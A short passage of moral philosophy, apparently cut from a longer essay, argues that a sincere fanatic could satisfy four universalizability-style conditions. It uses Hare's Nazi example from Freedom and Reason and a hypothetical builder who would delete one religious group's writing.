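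A sincere fanatic could still meet all four conditions. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi so committed to his ideals that he would want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. An equally committed builder might delete everything written by one religious group, and sincerely accept the deletion of his own writing if he belonged to it. Evidence could refute his rule if it rested on a false belief about the group, but not if it rested only on his values. His victims, like Lombardi's players, would have to object to the standard itself, not how he applied it.
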